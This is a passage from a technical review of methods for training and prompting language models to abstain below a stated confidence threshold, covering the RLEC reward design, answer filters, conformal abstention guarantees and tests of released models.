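The model made fewer errors as training went on, but its abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold t. At t = 0, where it should always answer, it abstained so often that it tended to solve fewer problems than a model trained for accuracy alone. At t = 1, where only certainty justifies an answer, it still gave wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a "noisy optimization landscape", in which the model struggles to learn one coherent strategy for every threshold from 0 to 1. They then turned to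 training the model to state its confidence instead.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried the same idea alongside their fixed-penalty models. They again trained Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, but with a penalty λ chosen at random for each prompt from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose at every step from λ = 0 to λ = 10, but only by 8 percentage points in total, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values.

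That average is central to their explanation. If a policy ignores the penalty in its prompt, its expected reward is

share right − 3.6 × share wrong,

which is exactly what the model with the fixed penalty of 3.6 maximizes. Training with random penalties can do better only if the model discovers behavior that depends on λ. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that training treats the varying penalties partly as noise in the reward and settles on the simpler policy first. They regard a single model that responds fully to the penalty as an open problem in optimization.

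In their results, a model also gains little on these problems by taking the penalty into account. If the five penalties are equally likely, using the model trained for each penalty scores an average of 0.669 points per problem, while using the λ = 1 model every time scores 0.651. Ignoring the penalty, as models do without training, therefore loses only about 0.02 points per problem, because the model solves 88% of these problems and the best decision is usually the same at every penalty.

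### How the algorithm erases the threshold

He and colleagues trace the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose the model generates eight responses to a question, four right and four wrong. The table shows how GRPO treats them at two thresholds.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
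| Group average | 0 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 5 |
| Advantages after subtracting the average | +1 and −1 | +5 and −5 |
| Advantages after dividing as well | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

An error loses nine times as many points at t = 0.9, but after the division the two groups have identical effects on the model. The same happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. If a share s of the responses earns the higher reward, the advantages are

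√((1 − s)/s) for those responses and −√(s/(1 − s)) for the rest.

The advantages no longer depend on the size of the rewards. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, for example, abstaining has an advantage of +1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is one point or nine.

After rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, the advantages depend on t only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, abstaining has an advantage of 0.30 at t = 0.5 and 0.89 at t = 0.9, so training encourages it more strongly at the higher threshold. But He and colleagues found that such mixed groups were rare in training and became rarer. Groups with a single outcome, which provide no training signal, eventually dominated, and most of the others had two outcomes.

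The same division explains Che and colleagues' result that every threshold moves to 50% when a model rarely answers. A model that used a 50% threshold for every prompt would abstain too much at t = 0 and too little near t = 1. Wu and colleagues reported this pattern, but it may have had other causes, since they didn't report which groups their model generated.

He et al. reproduced the failure in a longer training run with a different prompt. Throughout training, the model abstained at almost the same rate at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so neither the original wording nor the short training run fully explained the failure. Doubling the group size to 16, which roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses, didn't help either. On HotpotQA, the groups with all three outcomes still disappeared quickly. On mathematics, more of them survived, but the abstention rates still largely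 overlapped, so having more of these groups wasn't enough to separate the rates.

### Keeping the threshold in the reward

He et al. call their method Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC). It subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the table stay at ±1 for t = 0.5 and ±5 for t = 0.9.

Because large penalties at high thresholds now have their full effect on training, prompts with high thresholds can outweigh the others in updates to the shared model weights. A group of four right and four wrong answers has advantages of ±5 at t = 0.9 but only ±0.56 at t = 0.1. The number of groups with large advantages also varies from batch to batch, which makes the updates erratic.

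They therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number they can choose:

- a correct answer earns (1 − t)^b
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t(1 − t)^(b − 1).

Because all three rewards scale by the same factor, the best decisions are the same for every value of b. Setting b = 0 gives the original rewards, and b = 1 gives the bounded version from the theory, (1 − t, 0, −t).

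The choice of b changes how strongly training pushes the model at each threshold. The next table gives the advantage of a right answer in a group of four right and four wrong answers, and the advantage of an abstention in a group of four abstentions and four wrong answers.

| Calculation | Right answer, t = 0.5 | Right answer, t = 0.9 | Abstention, t = 0.5 | Abstention, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
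| With the division | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No division, b = 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| No division, b = 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| No division, b = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

At b = 0, avoiding an error counts nine times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.5, which gives the model a strong incentive to treat the two prompts differently. At b = 1, it counts less than twice as much. He and colleagues raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training because they wanted the strong incentive early and stability later.

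They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 competition mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. The HotpotQA prompts came from Damani and colleagues' version, which omits some of the relevant paragraphs. A tenth of the prompts had t = 0, and the rest had a random t of up to 0.9. The 0.9 limit caps the penalty at 9 points, and the prompts with t = 0 give the model regular practice at a threshold where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, so their model would almost never have trained on t = 0.

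The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is "at least" t confident, and otherwise to write "I am not sure." It doesn't mention points or penalties, unlike the prompt in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

### Which changes mattered

He et al. repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with parts of the method changed. When they put the division back, the abstention rates at different thresholds overlapped again. Since the rest of the method was the same, this is good evidence that the division can erase the threshold's effect on abstention in their setting. Removing the division doesn't seem to harm the model's ability to answer. Models trained for accuracy alone got 58.5% of the test questions right with the division and 58.2% without it.

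The next table compares choices of b, all without the division. The test results pool questions from eight benchmarks. AOC is the average shortfall of selective accuracy below t, and utility is the average score over thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

| Reward | Response to t during training | Forced accuracy | AOC | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b rising from 0 to 1 | Clear from about halfway | 57.40% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
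| b = 0 | Clear fairly early, but abstention fluctuated sharply | 56.95% | 0.010 | 0.222 |
| b = 0.5 | Clear after about 400 steps | 57.18% | 0.008 | 0.222 |
| b = 1 | Almost none | 58.29% | 0.029 | 0.198 |
| Accuracy only | – | 58.18% | 0.049 | 0.167 |

The rising schedule isn't clearly the best choice. Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 gave slightly better AOC and utility, but He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it preserved more forced accuracy. Its largest lead was on the 2024 AIME, where it got 19.8% right, against 16.3% for b = 0 and 15.6% for b = 0.5. That exam has 30 problems, so the lead amounts to about one problem, and each version had only one training run. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule, instead of scheduling b, gave lower forced accuracy but slightly better AOC and utility.

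The model with b = 1 barely responded to t, but its utility was only about 0.02 below the best in the table. Most of the improvement over the accuracy-only model came from abstaining at all. As in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment, responding to the threshold added little to the average score, which may be part of why models are slow to learn to do this.

He and colleagues attribute the failure at b = 1 to the weaker penalty for errors at high thresholds. A remark by Terven and colleagues, who trained a model with the same (1 − t, 0, −t) rewards and no division, suggests a further reason. If every response in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. A right answer earns (1 − t)^(b − 1) more than a wrong one, which is one point at every threshold when b = 1. In that case, t affects a group's advantages only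 if the group contains both answers and abstentions.

This cancellation may have contributed to the failure at b = 1, but neither team tested this. The coverage of Terven and colleagues' own model fell by only about two points when t rose from 0.65 to 0.85, which fits this explanation. But the cancellation can't be the full explanation, because the advantages in groups with both answers and abstentions still depend on t at b = 1, as the last row of the advantages table shows. Also, whatever the value of b, a group with no abstentions can't directly teach a model to abstain. At b = 0, such a group only makes the model learn more from its right and wrong answers when the threshold is high.

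The diagnosis also doesn't readily explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result. Their algorithm already left out the division, and their largest penalty was 10 points, close to He and colleagues' maximum of 9. In both respects their model resembled the b = 0 version of RLEC, which did learn to respond to the threshold. But they trained for 150 steps, while He and colleagues trained for nearly 600. Mohamadi and colleagues' model also solved most of its problems, whereas many of the HotpotQA prompts lacked the text needed to answer. Either difference could matter, and nobody has tested them separately.

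### What the trained models do

When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the TruthRL reward, with Explicit Risk Thresholding, or for accuracy alone barely changed, even though their prompts also included the threshold.

At t = 0.9, 81% of the model's answers were right. This is a failure, because a model that followed the rule would have got at least 90% right.

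Some rough arithmetic shows which questions the model gave up. The published averages appear to pool all the test questions, and if they do, the model got about 55% of them right and 26% wrong at t = 0.1. At t = 0.9 it got about 41% right and 10% wrong. About 46% of the answers it withheld at the higher threshold were therefore ones it had got right at the lower one, well inside the range of 10% to 90% that the rule would predict. The questions it declined even at t = 0.1 also seem to have been well chosen. Compared with its forced accuracy of 57.4%, it lost only about 2 points of right answers by declining 19% of the questions, so it would have got about 12% of those right. (Rounding could move this figure by several points.)

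The model also avoided the over-abstention that Wu and colleagues had seen at t = 0. Although He and colleagues count any abstention at that threshold as an error, the model's accuracy was within a point of the accuracy-only model's.

He and colleagues tested the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams with t varied in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95. Abstention rose steadily with t, apart from small reversals, and selective accuracy generally met or exceeded t. At low thresholds, errors fell while the share of right answers hardly changed, so the model mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. The trend continued from 0.90 to 0.95 with no abrupt change, although training had used no thresholds above 0.90. This is the most impressive result for RLEC, but it comes from two mathematics exams, and mathematics made up half of the training data. Sampling each problem many times makes the averages more precise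 without making the problems more varied.

He and colleagues also raised the 30-billion-parameter model's reasoning limit from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and trained it again. Its forced accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 27.3% to 39.0%, but its accuracy on MATH fell from 78.6% to 75.0%. On held-out problems from the mathematics training set, it abstained less at high thresholds, especially at 0.9, but still abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.5, as a sensible policy should when the model becomes better at the problems.

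### Comparison with stated confidence

He and colleagues also trained RLCR models of both sizes, again without the division, and hid any answer whose stated confidence was below t. In each table cell below, the first figure is calculated over all the questions pooled together, and the second is the average across the eight benchmarks, weighted equally.

| Model | Forced accuracy | AOC | Utility |
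|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, accuracy only | 58.18% / 47.09% | 0.049 / 0.151 | 0.167 / 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.35% / 46.35% | 0.090 / 0.156 | 0.235 / 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.40% / 46.57% | 0.013 / 0.114 | 0.214 / 0.153 |
| 30B, accuracy only | 63.97% / 52.29% | 0.045 / 0.130 | 0.195 / 0.088 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.24% / 52.10% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.236 / 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.14% / 52.42% | 0.001 / 0.083 | 0.261 / 0.188 |

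Neither method lost more than about a point of forced accuracy. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR had higher utility on the pooled questions and on six of the eight benchmarks. RLEC had a lower AOC at this size, but this is weak evidence in its favor, because most of RLCR's AOC of 0.090 probably comes from how the metric scores a model that gives no answers. RLEC's AOC on the 2024 AIME was also 0.090, probably for the same reason.

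At 30 billion parameters, RLEC did better on both measures. But nearly all of its lead in the equally weighted utility came from two benchmarks that test recall of facts:

| Benchmark | RLCR utility, 30B | RLEC utility, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.218 | 0.258 |
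| AA-Omniscience (facts from many fields) | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | −0.311 | −0.132 |
| MMLU-Pro (science exam questions) | 0.355 | 0.336 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.123 | 0.112 |

RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the five mathematics and science sets. On SimpleQA-Verified, the smaller RLCR model had a utility of −0.094, and the larger one did far worse, even though it could answer more of the questions correctly. There was only one training run for each method and size, so the comparison may partly reflect an RLCR run that happened to be overconfident about facts.

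RLEC offers finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model in this comparison reported its confidence to only one decimal place, so a rule applied to that confidence couldn't make it behave differently at thresholds of 0.72 and 0.78. RLEC also reached lower coverage, which matters to a user who needs very few errors. However, an RLCR model needs to answer only once for the user to apply any threshold to its stated confidence, while an RLEC model has to process the question again for each new threshold.

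### Large misses on factual questions

RLEC fell far short of its thresholds on obscure facts, even where it beat RLCR. On SimpleQA-Verified, its AOC was 0.381 for the smaller model and 0.368 for the larger one. Both models had negative utility there, so declining every question would have scored higher.

The larger model's figures suggest that it failed at choosing which questions to answer. Its forced accuracy was 8.3%, and an AOC of 0.368 implies that only about 9% of its answers were right on average at thresholds above zero, so it was hardly more likely to be right on the questions it answered than on the ones it declined. Its utility of −0.132 implies that it answered roughly two-fifths of the questions. By the same calculation, the RLCR model answered nearly nine-tenths with similar accuracy, so RLEC's lead on this benchmark came from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing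 them better.

He and colleagues attribute such errors to missing knowledge, which leaves few correct answers for the threshold to separate from wrong ones. Missing knowledge explains the model's low accuracy but not its failure to abstain, since a model that will be wrong nine times in ten should decline nearly everything at a threshold of 0.5. Wu and colleagues' stated-confidence model, trained on mathematics, was also far too confident on trivia. RLEC's training set had no ordinary trivia either. Its HotpotQA prompts always supplied paragraphs, so the model could learn to abstain when the text lacked the answer without learning how reliable its own recall was.

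On AA-Omniscience, the larger RLEC model had a forced accuracy of 20% and an AOC of 0.209, roughly the AOC that a constant selective accuracy of 30% would give. The model picked out questions it was more likely to get right, but at high thresholds it still answered far too many of the others.

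## Experiments comparing a trained policy with a separate answer filter

Training a model to follow the threshold t in its prompt takes a lot of computation, and the trained model may still give far too many wrong answers instead of abstaining. A developer could instead let the model answer everything and add a separate filter that estimates each answer's chance of being right and hides the answer if the estimate is below t. Comparing the two approaches shows whether training the model itself to abstain has any advantage over filtering its answers.

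Terven and colleagues tried both approaches in October 2026 on the same model, Qwen3-14B, with short trivia questions from TriviaQA and no access to documents. They trained four policies by reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, and the rewards were the bounded version from the theory, (1 − t, 0, −t). The model gave eight responses each time it saw a question. The policies differed as follows:

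| Policy | Responses compared with each other | Thresholds for each question | Threshold in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | one, repeated | same as the prompt |
| B | 8 | one, repeated | same as the prompt |
| C | 8 | all three | same as the prompt |
| D | 8 | all three | always 0.75 |

Terven and colleagues' filter shows the untrained model its own answer and prompts it to judge whether the answer is true. The filter then converts the difference z between the model's raw scores for the words "True" and "False" to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)). The researchers fitted a and b to 500 graded answers.

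They also trained a "selector", a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to predict whether an answer is right. It learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions. They then fitted separate values of a and b for it, using the same 500 answers as for the filter, and applied both the filter and the selector to the same answers from the untrained model.

### Results on TriviaQA

The test used 2,000 new questions and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which none of the policies had seen in training. These results combine both thresholds, and three training runs for each trained system:

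| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Policy A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 |
| Policy B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 |
| Policy C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Policy D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Reinforcement learning clearly taught the model to abstain, but all four policies had lower average utility than the filter, which needed only two fitted numbers. Terven and colleagues didn't test that difference statistically, so it may partly reflect chance.

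The selector answered more questions than the filter and had a lower error rate on them, but these gains came mostly from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems showed about 40% of their answers, and 16.2% of the selector's shown answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 0.85, the filter showed only two answers, while the selector showed 20.9% of its answers and got 11.3% of those wrong.

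The selector was also trained on many more graded answers than the filter. To check whether that explained its lead, Terven and colleagues refitted the filter's two numbers using the selector's 8,000 training answers, but the filter's utility didn't improve. The selector must therefore use information about the questions and answers that the model's own "True" or "False" judgment doesn't capture.

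### Three runs that disagree

Terven and colleagues planned five comparisons before testing. Four of them appear below, in points of utility per 100 questions. (The fifth, between the selector and the refitted filter, came out almost the same as the last row.)

| Comparison | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger groups (B − A) | −1.95 | +1.50 | +2.93 | +0.83 | −2.33 to +3.43 |
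| All thresholds per question (C − B) | +5.06 | +0.04 | −2.01 | +1.03 | −2.45 to +5.72 |
| Reward follows the prompt (C − D) | +5.10 | +7.47 | −1.85 | +3.58 | −2.24 to +8.42 |
| Selector − filter | +1.89 | +1.96 | +1.64 | +1.83 | +1.04 to +2.59 |

The intervals come from resampling both the questions and the training runs. With five comparisons, using 99% intervals keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value at roughly 5%. The intervals for the policies are wide because the runs differ even in which version does better, so they don't show that the changes have no effect. Making the reward follow the prompt had the largest average effect in the table, but three runs are too few to tell whether that effect is real.

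The training data and time were also unequal. After a timing check, Terven and colleagues halved the reinforcement learning set to 504 questions, about a quarter of what the selector had. The RLEC study by He et al. used 30,000 questions. However, each policy took about two hours to train, while each selector took under 40 minutes. The experiment is a fair guide to what a developer with one machine can expect, but it gives little evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with more data.

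Changing the confidence threshold t also had little effect on how often the policies abstained. Policy C's coverage barely fell between the two test thresholds. Policy D's fell slightly more, even though its reward ignored the threshold, so the wording of the prompt may explain all of the change. On a fixed set of 200 questions, raising t from 0.60 to 0.95 reduced the selector's coverage from 45.7% to 1.3%, but policy C's only from 29.8% to 24.5%.

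### Better answers or better abstentions

Reinforcement learning changes a model's answers as well as its abstentions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They adjusted a filter's cut-off until it answered as many questions as the trained policy, then compared selective risk. At coverage c,

selective risk = r/c − g − d × (1 − c)/c.

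Here r is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, g is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, as a share of the questions answered, and d is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. For example, a model with r = 40% and d = 85% that answers 70% of questions has a risk of 20.7% if training didn't improve its answers (g = 0), and 15.7% if g is 5 points.

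Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were each trained with the TruthRL reward on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the trained policies' abstentions replaced answers that the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter using token probabilities and 84.6% for one using semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning, and treats a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with g averaging 5.1 points.

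That suggested training the model for accuracy alone and adding the filter afterwards. The best version used a probe of the model's internal state. Across three versions of TruthRL, this combination had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 points lower. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, where risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher. The two approaches are therefore about equally good at matched coverage, and the filter's main advantage is that a developer can change its cut-off.

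TruthRL offered much less control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained versions of it for thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. They used GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation can erase such differences.

Accuracy training often damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe degraded less because it was refitted after training. But each cut-off was chosen to match the policy's coverage on the test questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a filter's cut-off can be set correctly for a given t.

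### A filter on unfamiliar questions

Terven and colleagues tested that by applying their filter and selector, without refitting, to 500 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without documents. The selector still ranked answers better than the filter did, but both had negative utility. At a threshold of 0.65, the shares of shown answers that were right were:

| System | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
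|---|---|---|
| Filter | 77% | 37% |
| Selector | 84% | 54% |

The fitted numbers a and b depend on how often the model is right on the calibration questions. When the untrained model had the threshold in its prompt, it got 57% of its answers right on TriviaQA and 26% on NQ-Open, so the odds of a right answer were almost four times lower on NQ-Open. If right answers received the same scores on both datasets, and wrong answers did too, the odds among the answers shown would fall by the same factor. About 47% of the answers shown by the filter would then be right, and about 58% of those shown by the selector.

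By this rough estimate, the harder questions account for most of the filter's drop in performance. The filter did worse than estimated because its scores also ranked answers less well on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA.

The selector did no better at meeting the stricter threshold of 0.85. It showed 4.3% of its answers, and 66% of those were correct. The filter had higher utility at that threshold only because it showed a single answer.

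A developer could refit a and b on graded answers from the new source, which should stop the selector from showing answers that lose points on average, but the developer would have to know that the questions have changed. Training the model's own stated confidence doesn't avoid the problem, because the models trained with RLCR and those trained by Wu and colleagues were less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

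### When the grader is wrong

Some correct answers on NQ-Open were marked wrong. Terven and colleagues graded by exact match, so an answer counted as right only if it matched a listed reference after minor clean-up. They then audited 150 responses across both datasets. ChatGPT proposed a verdict on each, and one person checked them all.

Of the 62 responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong, the audit judged 40 to be right, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. It confirmed all 64 that the grader had marked right. These proportions don't apply to the full test, because the audit deliberately sampled different combinations of grades and filter decisions.

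Correcting the audited responses barely changed the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA, which was 1.80 points per 100 questions after the corrections. On NQ-Open, the selector's utility rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Every correction from wrong to right raises the utility of a system that shows the answer, so reviewing all the responses might make the selector's utility on NQ-Open positive.

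Grading errors affect training as well, because the same grades served as the policies' rewards and the selector's training labels. Suppose a grader rejects a share e of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right then earns credit with probability p(1 − e), so a system that learns from these grades should answer only if

p > t/(1 − e).

If e is 20%, a threshold of 0.65 becomes 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 becomes 1.06, so the system should never answer. A strict grader therefore makes the system overcautious, and a test that uses the same grader won't reveal this.

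A language model isn't necessarily a safer grader than exact match. Terven and colleagues tried one but didn't use it because it gave the expected verdict in only 44 of 56 difficult cases.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Fitting a and b gives no assurance about how many errors a filter will let through. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, does. It takes any confidence score, a limit α on errors, and n graded calibration questions. It then picks the lowest cut-off at which

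(wrong answers shown + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the cut-off may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The calculation counts the next question as an error in advance, which brings the total to 50 errors in 500 questions.

The filter guarantees that the probability of showing a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. This guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. They are exchangeable if they are all drawn at random from the same source. This condition would not hold for a filter calibrated on TriviaQA and used on NQ-Open.

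This probability is the share of all questions, including those the system declines, that the system answers wrongly. It therefore equals coverage times selective risk, not selective risk alone. At a threshold of 0.65, Terven and colleagues' selector gave wrong answers to about 6.7% of all NQ-Open questions. That is well within a limit of 10%, yet 46% of the answers it showed were wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also describes the earlier guarantee as a bound on the probability of both answering and being wrong.

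Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method on Google's Gemini Pro, scoring each answer by how many of ten further samples agreed with it. With small calibration sets, choosing the cut-off without the added 1 sometimes let the rate of wrong answers exceed the limit. The choice of score mattered more on Temporal Sequences, a set of scheduling puzzles with some long answers. To keep wrong answers to about 8% of all questions there, the model had to abstain on 12% of questions with the agreement score and 23% with token probabilities.

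A user who sees only the answers will usually care more about selective risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, aim to limit it directly. For each candidate cut-off, they compute an upper confidence bound on this risk. They choose the most lenient cut-off whose bound is below the limit, α, or report that the limit is unattainable. By their theorem, with high probability over calibration sets, any cut-off the method returns meets the limit.

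Bounding the selective risk with confidence takes a fair number of graded answers. At 0.85, Terven and colleagues' filter accepted two answers, and both were right. This shows with 95% confidence only that the selective risk is below 78%. Showing that it is below 15% would take at least 19 right answers in a row, and more if the method checks several cut-offs.

On TriviaQA with a limit of 5%, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the method found a cut-off in 66 of 100 random splits of the data and then answered 24% of questions. For Vicuna-7B it found one in a single split, where 5.7% of the answers were wrong. The theorem allows this, because it counts finding no cut-off as a success. (The experiments also checked many cut-offs without the correction that the theorem requires, so it doesn't strictly cover them.)

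Both guarantees apply only to errors that the grader detects. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6, and by that standard Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of questions wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who used a language model as grader, found errors in 22% of answers even after keeping only the 73% in which Qwen2.5-7B was most confident. Different prompts and question samples may explain part of the gap, but lenient grading probably explains much of it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their grader by hand on 100 Temporal Sequences responses and estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured.

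### Learning the thresholds by reinforcement learning

Conformal methods usually fix the error level α in advance. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose it, leaving the language model unchanged. A small network picks two error levels, and calibration data turn these into two cut-offs on the model's uncertainty. The system gives a single answer if the uncertainty is below the lower cut-off, gives a set of plausible answers if it is between the two, and abstains if it is above the higher one. The reward favors accuracy, small sets and few abstentions, with a bonus for using a mix of all three outcomes.

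On ten sets of multiple-choice questions, some with images, the method reduced calibration error by roughly 70–85% compared with two standard conformal methods, and accuracy was usually similar or slightly higher. Tayebati and colleagues also report meeting a 90% coverage target. Their measure of coverage credits abstentions as well as outputs that include the right option, so a system could meet the target by declining more questions.

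A more serious problem is that the earlier version computed the reward on the test questions, so the network could adapt to the same questions that later measured its performance. Choosing α by its results also breaks the usual conformal argument, and the paper acknowledges that learned policies may overfit or distort the guarantee. The published version, *CAP* (2025), chooses a separate risk level for each question and adds a guarantee that the learned policy's measured coverage reliably estimates its true coverage. A developer could use this to judge how far to trust the measurement, but it doesn't ensure that the policy reaches 90% coverage.

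## How released models respond to stated penalties and thresholds

Fitting a filter or training a policy takes graded answers and computing time. A user with access only to a finished model can instead state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models this way on SimpleQA, the models still answered far too often. In other tests, the effect of such prompts ranged from almost no change to abstention on nearly every question.

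### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (a medical exam) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt allowed abstention, gave the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100 points) and asked the model to maximize its expected score. A control prompt had no penalty. Google has since released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, so the test covered an older generation of models.

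The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, neither rate changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. The next table shows what this would mean for a model that answers everything and gets 90% right:

| Penalty | Threshold | Average score per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | +0.80 |
| 5 | 83.3% | +0.40 |
| 25 | 96.2% | −1.60 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −9.10 |

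At penalties of 1 and 5, answering almost everything may be close to the best policy, so a flat abstention rate there is weak evidence of failure. At penalties of 25 and 100, the model would do much better by declining every question and scoring 0. Models trained to reason had no advantage, and in some cases their accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override thousands of training steps that favored any answer over none. Overconfidence could also explain the results. A model that puts its chance of solving a school problem at 99.9% should answer even when an error loses 100 points. The test didn't compare the models' choices with their confidence in each answer. Grading errors also matter at this penalty, because if the answer key were wrong on 1% of questions, even a perfect solver would fall just below the threshold of 100/101. But some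 models acknowledged the penalty, reasoned about their uncertainty and answered anyway, which favors Mohamadi and colleagues' explanation.

They also cite several earlier studies, including the 2025 benchmark AbstentionBench, as evidence that models trained with RLVR are worse at abstaining than the models they started from. AbstentionBench's questions are largely unanswerable, so a model could do well on it and still guess at facts it doesn't know, such as an obscure person's birthday. Comparing a reasoning model with its own predecessor comes closer to isolating the effect of training than comparing models from different companies. Shi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence still, because it changed only the training data.

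### Do models use their own confidence?

A model might not respond to a penalty because it has no internal signal of its chance of being right, or because it has one but doesn't use it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that models do use. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with one right answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility, and gave 1,000 of these questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

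In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, using 1,000 other questions to rescale its probabilities to match its accuracy. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it's "better to be safe than sorry". Models were more likely to abstain on questions where they had been less confident in the first phase. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to these choices to find the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. This threshold is implicit because no prompt had mentioned one.

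Ackermann and Emanuilov would expect a model to abstain on the kinds of question that its training associated with "I don't know", regardless of its confidence. To test such explanations, the researchers added three other predictors to the curve: the question's difficulty (measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs), the amount of relevant text that a search could find, and a numerical summary of the question's content. Confidence had an effect roughly ten times as large as those of the other predictors.

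That is still a correlation, so in the third phase they intervened on Gemma's internal activations. They took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a large lead over the abstention option, and 25 that it had answered correctly with a small lead. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

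The intervention shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted questions by the lead over the abstention option, so the two sets also differed in how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, an average of 12% in one and 27% in the other. The difference between the sets' average activations may therefore partly represent an inclination to choose option 5. A follow-up analysis found that the intervention worked mainly by moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers, not by changing the rule that turns probabilities into choices. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so any large enough shift in probability between them had to change how often it abstained.

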